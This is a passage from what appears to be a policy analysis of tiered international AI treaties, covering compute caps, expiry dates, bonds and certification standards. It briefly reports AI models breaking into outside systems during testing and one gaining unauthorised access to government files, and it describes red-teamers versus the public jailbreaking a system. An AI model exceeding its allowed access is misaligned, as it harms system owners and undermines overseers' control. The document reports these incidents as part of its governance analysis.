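Under the rules in force in August, the United States would probably have failed on capacity. The government's review of new frontier models was voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework. American models with open weights were reportedly exempt (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Trager and colleagues would require developers to submit their plans to a regulator before training. In October the administration's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, but this requirement would meet only part of such a standard.

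China might fail on security if the standard counts openly releasing a model above the threshold as a failure to protect its weights. Some American companies would have the same problem. No treaty opens either country's frontier laboratories to international inspectors.

The incumbents' conduct is also open to question. Mint reported that some advanced models broke into outside systems during testing in 2026. In September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Any serious security standard would require developers to keep models inside the test environment, so this would count as a breach.

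A country need not lose its tier over one breach. Judges should look at the developer's logs and incident report to see how quickly it noticed, whom it told and what it fixed. If every reported incident led to demotion, developers would learn not to report incidents. Taveria's clean record doesn't prove it would do better, since it has never run a system capable of breaking out. A sensible rule would suspend the developer's licence first and demote the state if its regulator failed to act.

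Demoting the United States would be hard. In Trager and colleagues' scheme, the organisation would withdraw the certificate and other states would impose the trade bans. Importers would have to give up many American products, while a ban on selling chips and models to the United States would hardly hurt a country that designs most of them. FATF has never put the United States on its list of states with weak controls, even though its 2016 evaluation gave the country the lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies. It listed Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but the American marks were better overall than theirs, so this need not be favouritism.

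Aviation has a more hopeful example. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after, while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States grounded it three days after the crash. Foreign regulators could act because each controlled its own airspace. States could similarly refuse to run models from a suspended American developer, which would reduce its sales but not stop a training run in Texas. To stop the run, they would need to cut off the developer's chips, most of which come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands both depend heavily on American security guarantees, so they might well refuse to cut off the supply.

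### Objections and design replies

Incumbent states know the most about frontier systems, so they would probably write the criteria. They could, for instance, require every evaluator to have worked on a frontier model, which only their own citizens could easily satisfy. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could protect its secrets by recommending a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it. An applicant then couldn't tell whether the rule was meant to reduce a danger or to keep out a competitor.

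The criteria should therefore be published along with the danger each one addresses, much as WTO judges demanded objective standards for tariff preferences in 2004. Stauffacher, who discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped prepare his text, proposes that safety rules depend on what systems can do rather than who built them. If the reasons for a rule must stay secret, a few cleared experts from states without frontier companies could check them. Changes could also require separate majorities of frontier states and other states, as in the ozone treaty.

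Standards may also rise as applicants get closer to meeting them. Suppose Taveria applies in 2028, when it meets 12 of 20 requirements, and by 2030 it meets 18. If the incumbents have added six in the meantime, Taveria is still eight short. To prevent this, the agreement could freeze the list for each applicant for a fixed period, say four years. A freeze with no exceptions would be unsafe, because better algorithms and new kinds of attack can make old requirements inadequate. Judges could allow an urgent addition, but only after the incumbents had met it.

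Poor states may be unable to afford certification. Stauffacher notes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and many lack even basic data protection rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, objected that "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). A high threshold would partly meet his concern. Stauffacher's would start at 10^26 to 10^27 operations, at least a hundred times Trager and colleagues' figure, so Mongolia could develop ordinary AI without a certificate. But it would also leave more powerful systems outside the rules.

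Funded preparation can work for states that do want a certificate. After ICAO found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan then resolved the problem. Trager and colleagues' monitoring service would similarly mean that a small state need not build its own technical agency.

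But a state with a certificate would still have to pay for its training runs. Most low- and middle-income countries probably couldn't fund a frontier run alone. Stauffacher claims that none could, which is too strong, since China was a middle-income country when it built its first frontier models. For the countries that couldn't, the right to obtain a system matters more than the right to build one. They could also share a regional computing centre, whose host state would need the certificate.

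A successful merit tier would let more states build AI, which could be dangerous even if each state was careful. If every large training run had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, ten runs a year would carry a risk of about 1 per cent, and a hundred runs nearly 10 per cent. The parties could cap the total number of runs or the total compute. With a cap of 12 equal runs, two qualified states could have six each, and if a third qualified, each would have four. Competition could still make states more careless with each run, and the safety standards would have to prevent that.

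The cap becomes another way to keep newcomers out unless they get a share of it. But each new member's share leaves less for the incumbents, which gives them a strong reason to fail applicants, so independent judges are essential. Trager and colleagues suggest electing the organisation's staff for limited terms, with quotas for regional representation. Judges should also stay out of cases involving their own country or one competing with it for the same training runs. Independent judges will be hard to find, because many people who can assess a frontier laboratory work for one or hope to. Barring judges from joining a developer for several years after they leave the post would help, though it would deter some candidates.

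### The five tests

A merit tier does well on status if it judges conduct and capacity and requires the incumbents to pass on the first day. The American programme for trusted partners fails this test because partners can't see a standard they could meet.

To leave its tier, Taveria could cite a list of requirements and a deadline for the judges' ruling. Incumbents must not be able to veto the result. Malawi would have little practical chance of leaving unless it could join a regional centre or obtain the systems it needed from someone else.

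Public criteria alone don't satisfy the authorship test, because states below the threshold also need votes on the threshold, the standards and the cap. Trager and colleagues would seat both frontier and non-frontier states on the organisation's board, but also suggest reserving seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does. Reserving a majority of seats for them would fail the test.

The payment test requires guaranteed money for preparation. Without it, poorer states have to pay for the chance to qualify for a merit tier.

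The interest test is the hardest, because incumbents benefit whenever an applicant fails. A merit tier can limit their power over the result. But a government that already has frontier laboratories may prefer no agreement to one that lets Taveria take some of its training runs and foreign judges suspend the rest.

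## Time limits on AI restrictions: a date, a condition or a later decision

A government that won't let foreign judges rule on its laboratories might still accept a time limit, because a date arrives without anyone having to make a ruling. But two different things could end in the model agreement: the limit on training, which the parties could raise or abolish, and the exemption that lets the upper tier license training above that limit.

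Raising the limit does not necessarily end the exemption. Suppose the limit starts at 10^25 operations and the parties raise it to 10^26 after five years. Kenya may then use ten times as much compute as before. If American companies hold licences for runs of 10^28 by then, they can still use a hundred times as much as Kenya. The exemption stops giving them an advantage only when the limit is higher than any run a company would want to carry out.

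The parties could also end the exemption and keep the limit. The United States and China would then have to stay below 10^25 like everyone else, which would make all the parties legally equal without permitting additional dangerous training. A promise that "the restrictions end in 2032" could mean ending either the limit or the exemption, so the treaty has to specify which.

### When to relax a limit that binds everyone

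Finke gives the most detailed analysis of how a limit should end. In his scenario, the NATO members and China have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model, and some states outside the agreement have a much smaller but real ability to develop advanced AI. The signatories can't switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap applies equally to all signatories, so there is no upper tier and no exemption to end.

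Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the cap by a step. Finke judges the possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: does the condition track whether the dangers have really fallen, even when companies try to game it?
- Verifiability: can all the parties tell whether somebody has met it?
- Sovereignty: does a state that changes its mind have a way out?
- Precedent: have earlier treaties used something similar successfully?

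He gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Less fearful governments would care less about accuracy.

| What loosens the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing; no condition | medium | high | low | medium |
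| A fixed date | low | high | medium | high |
| A state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A joint global AI project exists | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | not rated | not rated | high | medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a harm. He also warns that someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause incidents on purpose.

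"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It gets the only high mark for accuracy, but tests of it can be misleading. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have loosened the cap too early.

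Finke therefore recommends that the parties start with a fixed period and write the conditions during it. They would sign for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

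Finke bases the notice period on how long a data centre takes to build. He imagines that a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Without such an outsider, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

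Extending the cap requires agreement, so it apparently lapses if the parties agree on nothing. A state that wants the cap to end can refuse every proposal. Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could decide if unanimity looks too hard to reach. In a tiered agreement, the incumbents would probably want to be that group, and they could then extend the lower tier's restriction on their own.

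### A limit without an end date

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty of unlimited duration in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would ban every party, including the United States and China, from training AI with more than 10^24 operations.

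They set no end date mainly because nobody knows how long it will take to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might also be too short. Leaders who later decide that a shorter halt is enough can end it early. The suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence.

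They also want to restrict research, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the limit five years after signature would be as capable as one that needed 243 times as much compute at signature. Without research controls, the limit would lose much of its effect before any five-year date arrived.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but within that year it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. Other states could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A state can therefore leave the treaty without ever regaining the right to train. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure could set off a race. Their notice period gives the other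 states time to disarm the departing one, while Finke's helps it keep up with a rival.

The ban on training applies equally to all parties, but the United States and China have more control over changing it. They initially make up the executive council, which can amend the treaty by consensus, so either of them can veto a relaxation. The other parties may recommend changes, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, also bars states outside the treaty from owning chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. This second division, between members and outsiders, would remain if the parties raised the training limit without changing the rule on chips.

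### Proposals for a dated pause

Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026, comes closest to combining a dated pause with tiers. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers it as a recommendation. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China in this scenario reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Until the pause, both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.

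Under the plan, two governments would decide how capable AI models could become, and everyone could use the same models. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. But *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, describes the other states as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

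The essay gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The project estimates that a cheating government could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips and, after more than ten years, might use them to gain a decisive advantage. Training also keeps getting cheaper, which will eventually make secret projects too small to find. Yet an observer state could not enforce 2040 as a deadline. The contributor thinks that if trustworthy AI advisers said superintelligence would not be safe until 2100, the world should wait until then.

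In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run approved ones. One of the researchers, Wesley Holliday, spoke of a pause of "maybe 10 years" in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group wrote that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. When the pause ended, a state without chip factories would still have to wait for other countries to resume production and agree to sell.

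American developers prefer shorter or conditional limits. On 30 November Dario Amodei suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He still rejects a full pause. The same day, OpenAI proposed that limits on superhuman AI could change as safeguards improve, starting with developers' ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) mentions no end date. Neither proposal sorts states into tiers.

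Gan, an economist, questions whether two rivals could keep up a long pause. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing while development stops, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarted could reach the frozen frontier. The other country would have less time to respond, so it would need more expensive monitoring to deter cheating.

In the main example, the weaker country starts six months behind. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but two years later it would need only 5.74 months. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, well short of five years. The inputs are illustrative and include compute that doubles every six months. An agreement that also slowed chip production should last longer. But a negotiator who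 chooses a distant date for safety's sake may get a treaty that collapses earlier.

### Five years later, with alignment unsolved

Suppose the parties sign the model agreement in 2027 and promise to revisit it after five years. By 2032 nobody can show that a frontier system is safe. Taveria, the invented middle-income state from the last section, has kept its word and demands the rights it was promised.

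| What the treaty provides | Taveria in 2032 | United States and China in 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The restriction on Taveria ends on a date | may train above the limit | may train above the limit |
| The exemption ends on a date | must stay below the limit | must stay below the limit |
| The restriction ends once alignment is solved | still waits, with no date | may train above the limit |
| The parties decide in 2032; without agreement the restriction lapses | can refuse any deal and then train | must offer Taveria something to keep it below the limit |
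| The parties decide in 2032; without agreement the restriction continues | waits until the incumbents agree | can refuse any deal and keep training |

Ending Taveria's restriction on a fixed date would keep the promise but could be reckless, because the other lower-tier states would gain the same right that day and some might use it with weaker security than Taveria has.

A condition avoids this, but in the table's version, a lack of progress holds back only Taveria. If nobody knows how to make a frontier system safe, that is a reason to stop American training runs too. Incumbents might answer that they have to study advanced systems to align them. This is a serious argument, and Plan A relies on a version of it, but it would justify licences for safety research with published results, not for commercial models. Incumbents would also profit until the condition is met, and they would do most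 of the research that determines when that happens.

If the time limit is left to a later decision, who has to make concessions depends largely on what happens when the parties fail to agree. If the restriction then lapses, Taveria has real bargaining power, but one reckless government can also block an extension that everyone else considers necessary. If the restriction continues, the promise to decide in 2032 is worth little more than the promised review of the Security Council veto.

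It would be better to end the exemption on a fixed date and raise the limit only when a condition is met. The United States and China would lose their licences for runs above the limit in 2032, and the limit would rise for everyone once the evidence justified it. Taveria would get equal rights on schedule, but this would not entitle it to train above the limit. The treaty should therefore promise equal rights from the start, but not that Taveria will be allowed to train such models.

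Incumbents would have a reason to carry out their largest runs in 2031. Finke warns of similar preparations before a cap expires. Negotiators could shrink the exemption each year, for example by cutting the upper tier's total licensed compute from 100 units in the first year to 80, 60, 40 and 20. That would leave little compute for a rush in the last year. Incumbents might still not stop when the exemption ends, and past expiry dates are not an encouraging precedent where military power is at stake.

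### What a five-year wait costs

Countries lost little by waiting to give up CFCs under the ozone treaty, because a refrigerator made with CFCs worked about as well as a newer one. A country kept below the AI frontier for five years could lose far more, because the frontier moves quickly and developers use each generation of models to help build the next.

Finke cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. A five-year tier would last more than eight times as long as that gap. Several leading Chinese models have open weights, so a country without a frontier laboratory may now be able to use systems not much further behind, provided it has the chips to run them. If the treaty stopped open-weight releases above the limit, it would take away access that poorer countries already have.

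The gap between the tiers could grow quickly. If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a seven-month lag means a difference of about 3.4 times, and a five-year lag, or 15 doublings, means a difference of 32,768 times. If the lower tier's systems could still do only one-hour tasks after five years, the upper tier's could do tasks that take a person about 16 years of full-time work. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether any such trend will continue through 15 doublings. With one doubling a year, the five-year difference would be only 32 times.

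The lower tier's capabilities would also grow. Unless the treaty restricted research on algorithms, better ones would let the lower tier train more capable models within its permitted runs. It would also have access to the upper tier's models. That access could give Taverian doctors and teachers most of the benefit immediately, but it wouldn't give Taverian engineers the practice in training and securing a frontier system that they would need after the exemption or the restriction ended.

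Neither way of ending the tiers removes the incumbents' lead. If Taveria gained the right to train in 2032, five years behind, it would have to advance twice as fast as the incumbents to catch up by 2037. Even a halted leader keeps its advantage for a while. In Gan's example, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That share shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes a year to make up a six-month lag.

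If the exemption ends instead, the incumbents must stop new training runs above the limit but may still own the models they trained under licence. A rule that let them keep using those models while forbidding anyone else to build similar ones would work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 date. The agreement should therefore cover what happens to existing models. The parties could shut down the most dangerous ones and place the rest under joint control, giving every member access on the same terms. The incumbents would still have their trained staff, data centres and profits, and only compensation during the wait could offset those advantages.

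### The five tests

A time limit doesn't help with status. Neither does a condition about the state of alignment research, because meeting it depends on what scientists know, not on how a government has behaved.

A date passes the exit test if the tier lapses by default and the incumbents can't extend it alone. A condition such as "alignment is solved" fails because Taveria can't meet it by its own efforts or tell when it will be met. Finke's proposal to defer the decision passes as he designed it, but would fail if the incumbents formed the group that decides on extensions. Ending the exemption passes in a limited sense, because Taveria leaves the lower tier when the upper tier disappears but still isn't free to train.

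The proposals differ most on who sets the terms. In Finke's proposal, all the parties must agree on the conditions for relaxing restrictions. Scher and colleagues leave amendments to a two-member council, and the observers in Plan A barely vote.

Compensation for the states that must wait depends on other terms of the agreement, but even a short wait can justify a large sum when the field moves fast. Plan A at least promises these states a share of the wealth. An end date limits how long incumbents profit from their exemption, but they might gain more from five years of rapid AI progress than from decades of a privilege in textiles. The more valuable their lead is by the fifth year, the more reason they have to look for a way to keep it.

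## Making a promised expiry credible when incumbents gain from delay

In the model agreement, Taveria has to keep its promise before the incumbents keep theirs. From 2027 it trains nothing above the limit and admits inspectors, and in return the tiers are due to end in 2032. By then the incumbents have had five years of compliance that Taveria can't take back. They can announce, perhaps correctly, that the danger is still too great, keep Taveria below the limit and go on training above it themselves.

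### Promises that look worse once they have worked

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make a plan in good faith, learn nothing new and still want to abandon it later. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Patents are one of the paper's examples. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if the government cancelled the patent and let anyone copy it. Inventors who foresee this will invent less.

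A government that always picks the best option for the moment can do worse than one that has committed to a rule in advance. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government allows more inflation, hoping to reduce unemployment. People expect this and plan for it, so inflation rises and unemployment doesn't fall.

Lower-tier states that expect the tiers to be extended will hide some of their chips or refuse to sign. Incumbents would then lose much of the safety they wanted from the agreement, so in 2027 they have a reason to bind themselves to the expiry date. Kydland and Prescott thought a majority of workers might likewise choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save more if they expect to keep their savings, and the extra capital raises wages.

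Kydland and Prescott's case against discretion assumes a government that wants what its citizens want, so it does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Even well-meaning incumbents would therefore have trouble making a promised expiry credible, and the conflict between their interests and Taveria's makes the problem worse.

Economists responded by studying institutions that make promises harder to break. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research and describes them as arguably an important factor in the low inflation that followed. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules could take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Under a similar rule, incumbents who wanted an extension in 2032 would have to say so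 in 2030. But they could claim an emergency, and no court or parliament has authority over both the United States and China.

### A small model of the temptation

Suppose the incumbents act as one and choose, on the expiry date, between ending the tier and extending it for good. Four quantities matter:

- g is what they gain each year from the delay.
- c is what they lose each year because other states stop complying.
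- K is a bond, something valuable that they forfeit once if they extend.
- δ (delta) is how much they value next year compared with this year. At 0.9, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

An extension brings g − c this year, δ(g − c) next year, δ²(g − c) the year after, and so on. The total is (g − c)/(1 − δ), so the incumbents honour the expiry if

(g − c)/(1 − δ) ≤ K.

The numbers below are invented.

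| Situation | g | c | δ | Smallest sufficient bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few states stop complying | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 60 |
| Most states stop complying | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Few stop, and incumbents are more patient | 10 | 4 | 0.95 | 120 |
| Few stop, and the gain grows by 5% a year | 10 at first | 4 | 0.9 | about 142 |

A stronger response from other states can replace most of the bond. If c reaches 10, incumbents gain nothing from delay and no bond is needed. More patient incumbents are more tempted to delay, because the gain arrives every year and they lose the bond only once. Patience often has the opposite effect, making a state easier to hold to a bargain because it cares more about future cooperation.

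If g grows by about 11 per cent a year or more while c stays the same, no bond is large enough. The value of a lead in AI could plausibly grow that fast. A yearly charge would work better because it could rise with g. In the first row, a charge of 6 a year removes the whole gain, and it keeps working in the second year of an extension. A one-off bond does not, because incumbents that have already lost it have nothing more to lose by extending again.

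The gain also depends on what companies expect. Kydland and Prescott describe a flood plain where nobody should build. If people do build there, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they know this. American developers who expect an extension might similarly build data centres that pay off only if their licences continue after 2032. If the exemption then ended, workers would lose jobs and investors would lose money, so the government would be under pressure to protect them. A law against building solves the problem on the flood plain, and an AI treaty could likewise ban new data centres that would be profitable only with an extension.

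The model's most important omission is uncertainty about the danger. Suppose that letting Taveria train would also cause the incumbents expected losses of d a year from accidents and misuse. Their gain from extending is then g + d − c. If d is 20, the first row requires a bond of 260, so a bond of 60 would not prevent an extension, and perhaps it shouldn't. Taveria would see the incumbents give up 60 and extend the tier, but it could not tell whether they feared an accident or wanted to keep their lead.

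The model also assumes that somebody can seize the bond and that other states will stop complying. A government that relies on American security guarantees might protest but keep complying. The incumbents also include decision-makers with different time horizons. A president facing an election may care mostly about the next two years, while a developer's investors look further ahead.

### Devices that change the calculation

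| Device | What it changes | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tier lapses unless excluded states agree to extend it | raises c, since an extension without consent is an open breach | incumbents buy votes or use other restrictions |
| Excluded states may drop some duties if incumbents miss the date | raises c | dropping the duties is too dangerous to be a believable threat |
| A third party holds money, chips or model access | creates K | the assets lose value, or the holder gives in to pressure |
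| Incumbents transfer rights and resources in stages | lowers g by the final date | incumbents leave the best part until last, or stop early |
| Independent experts report on the danger | raises c if they contradict the incumbents | the experts lack access or independence |
| Each extension tightens the limits on incumbents | lowers g | secret training, or better algorithms |

**Lapse by default.** In the model agreement, the United States and China are in the upper tier and the other 38 states are in the lower one. If an extension needs the consent of two thirds of the lower tier, the incumbents have to persuade 26 governments. They might do so with better aid, which would at least compensate those states for waiting, or with private favours to a few leaders. Finke points out that an expiry date also gives lobbyists an occasion to concentrate their efforts. A secret ballot would make votes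 harder to buy, because the buyer couldn't check how a government had voted.

Expiry would end only the treaty restriction. The United States could let Taveria's restriction expire and refuse to sell the country chips the next day, so the incumbents would also have to promise not to replace the restriction with export controls.

Incumbents might argue that circumstances have changed. Finke quotes Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state can sometimes leave a treaty because of a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Negotiators could weaken that argument by stating in the treaty that alignment may still be unsolved in 2032 and specifying what happens if it is.

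The treaty could require every member to respect patents on AI technology and keep its market open to the upper tier's AI services, then suspend those duties automatically if the tier outlasts its date. These duties protect the incumbents' profits, so the incumbents would have a reason to meet the date. Taveria could go on admitting inspectors. The incumbents might not believe a threat to expel the inspectors, because doing so would make a disaster more likely in Taveria too. One small market hardly matters to an American developer, so c becomes large only if many states act together, and the incumbents could try to prevent that by offering some of them separate deals.

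Iran and the United States set a precedent for a bond between hostile states when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. They put $1 billion of Iranian assets in an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, to pay American claims that a tribunal upheld. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It stopped doing so in the 1990s, and the tribunal later found it in breach. But the weaker state supplied that bond, from money the United States had already frozen. In an AI agreement, the stronger states would have to hand over assets that nobody could otherwise take from them.

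Money is the easiest asset to hold, but the amount may be small compared with the value of the lead. Chips are directly useful to Taveria but lose value over time. If their value halves every two years, a bond of chips worth 60 in 2027 is worth about 11 in 2032, which is just enough in the table's second row and far too little in the first.

Access to a model may lose its value even sooner. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Unless the treaty stopped such releases, Taveria could soon download something as good as the model in the vault. Incumbents would therefore have to replace the deposited model regularly, and every copy would give thieves another target.

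Some researchers have proposed that signatories hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, which they could withhold to stop development. Finke mentions this more ambitious idea but does not rely on it. If lower-tier states held some of the keys, they could remove most of g as soon as the incumbents missed the date. But the technology isn't ready, a government could use its key for blackmail, and incumbents could secretly build chips that need no key.

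**Transfers in stages.** Suppose the incumbents give up a fifth of their advantage each year, for instance by moving licensed training into a joint project. When only the last fifth remains, g is 2, which is less than a c of 4, so they gain nothing by stopping there. At the first transfer, however, g is still 10, so their incentive to stop is as strong as it would be without stages.

Stages therefore bring the test forward without removing it. That helps Taveria because, if the incumbents weren't going to keep their promise, it would find out in 2028, after losing one year instead of five. The treaty has to specify what each stage contains, or the incumbents will do what textile importers did and leave the valuable part until the end. Stages that give Taveria dangerous capabilities also need the same safeguards as any other training.

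Incumbents will find it harder to cite safety as a reason for delay if a credible independent body disagrees with them. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers recommend outside evaluators because developers have a conflict of interest when testing their own products, and they propose a network of government safety institutes with the power to pause development.

The difficulty is that the most revealing tests require access to a model's weights, and an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. If so, the only government evaluators who fully understood American models would be American. Other institutes would have to accept their results or rely on weaker tests.

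The experts should also judge whether a training run in Taveria would be more dangerous than the same run in Texas under the same safeguards. If it wouldn't be, the danger is no reason for different rules. Asking them whether frontier AI is still dangerous would be less useful, because the answer could justify any extension.

The tests may not settle even that. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous in practice. For example, answering biology questions is much easier than making a weapon. So incumbents could present every impressive test result as a reason to wait. Righetti suggests tests that would convince sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts to create a bioweapon. A treaty could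 require evidence of that standard for any extension, though it takes time to collect and some of the experiments would be risky.

The treaty could cut the incumbents' licensed compute each time they postpone the expiry. Suppose each extension lasts a year and g halves from one to the next, from 5 in the first to 2.5 in the second. With c at 4, the incumbents would gain 1 from the first extension and lose 1.5 from the second, so they would want at most one extra year.

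Cutting incumbents' compute would not necessarily reduce their advantage. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, incumbents whose compute is halved can still train with the equivalent of 1.5 times the previous year's compute. To reduce what they can train, the treaty would have to cut their allowance by more than two thirds a year or also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. The models they already own would remain valuable too. Secret training runs could be detected only by inspections inside the United States and China.

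A lapse by default and automatic cuts are the strongest pair, because neither requires a new decision in 2032 from the states that would lose by it. A yearly payment from money deposited in advance could compensate Taveria for any extension. If the incumbents ignore the treaty, though, the only consequences left are the loss of the deposited assets and the reaction of other states.

### If the danger is real in 2032

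The hardest case for an expiry date is when incumbents say training is too dangerous and independent experts agree. Ending Taveria's restriction on schedule would then be reckless. The parties could either extend the tier or let the incumbents' exemption expire, so that the limit applies to everyone.

| | Extend the tier | Extend the limit to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may train above the limit | the incumbents | nobody |
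| Who gives something up | the lower tier | mainly the incumbents |
| Who gains by exaggerating the danger | the incumbents | states that want to hold the leaders back |
| Main risk | an accident in an incumbent's laboratory | secret training, or an incumbent leaving |

A universal limit addresses the danger more directly, because the incumbents run the largest training projects. It also makes their warnings easier to believe. Incumbents gain 10 a year from extending the tier, whether or not they fear the danger. Under a universal limit they would give up that 10, so they have little reason to ask for one unless they expect to avoid more than 10 in harm.

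Their refusal would be weaker evidence that training is safe, because they might believe in the danger but expect a rival to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before someone else did. A universal limit therefore needs inspections everywhere.

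Scher and colleagues also accept that their own universal limit would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They consider these losses smaller than the risk of continuing to race. An American government that does not think the risk is that large will not accept the limit.

Incumbents might ask to keep training so that advanced AI can automate the research needed to make AI safe. Anthropic's alignment researchers have made automating this research a key focus. According to Scher and colleagues, the plan might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or too untrustworthy to help. Even if the plan worked, it would justify licences only for safety research.

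A universal limit would also have to cover the models that the incumbents already own. Scher and colleagues point out that stopping new training isn't enough if one of these models could cause a catastrophe just by running.

Lower-tier states have their own reason to exaggerate the danger. A universal limit slows the leaders, so Taveria might vote to keep it after the danger had passed. So neither group alone should control the decision to raise the limit. Requiring a majority in each group would prevent that, but it would also let either group block a justified increase.

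The incumbents might still choose to leave the agreement rather than stop. Taveria would then have to choose between a longer tier and no limits at all, and it could reasonably accept the longer tier if the danger was great. It should then insist that the extension last only one year, with payment from the deposited funds, a cut in the incumbents' compute and another vote at the end. These terms would make a further extension less attractive, though they wouldn't make this one fair.

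### Do incumbents already use safety to protect their lead?

Lower-tier governments would judge any request for an extension partly by how the leading developers behave now. Amodei's September essay, which called on those developers to slow down together, set off a fierce argument about their behavior. He proposed giving outside evaluators, such as the AI testing group METR, desks and access badges at the companies.

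Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) called this an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules or officials meant to restrain them. It argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up can't. Amodei also wanted the government to mediate talks between competitors about their pace (such talks could otherwise break antitrust law), but he did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel" and said that METR was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

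The point about fixed costs is sound, though it matters less if audits apply only to very large training runs, which few start-ups can afford. The point would also apply to Taveria, since a state with one large data centre would pay about as much for its first certificate as the United States would. The charge about METR is a reason to choose evaluators whom no developer or investor funds, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong.

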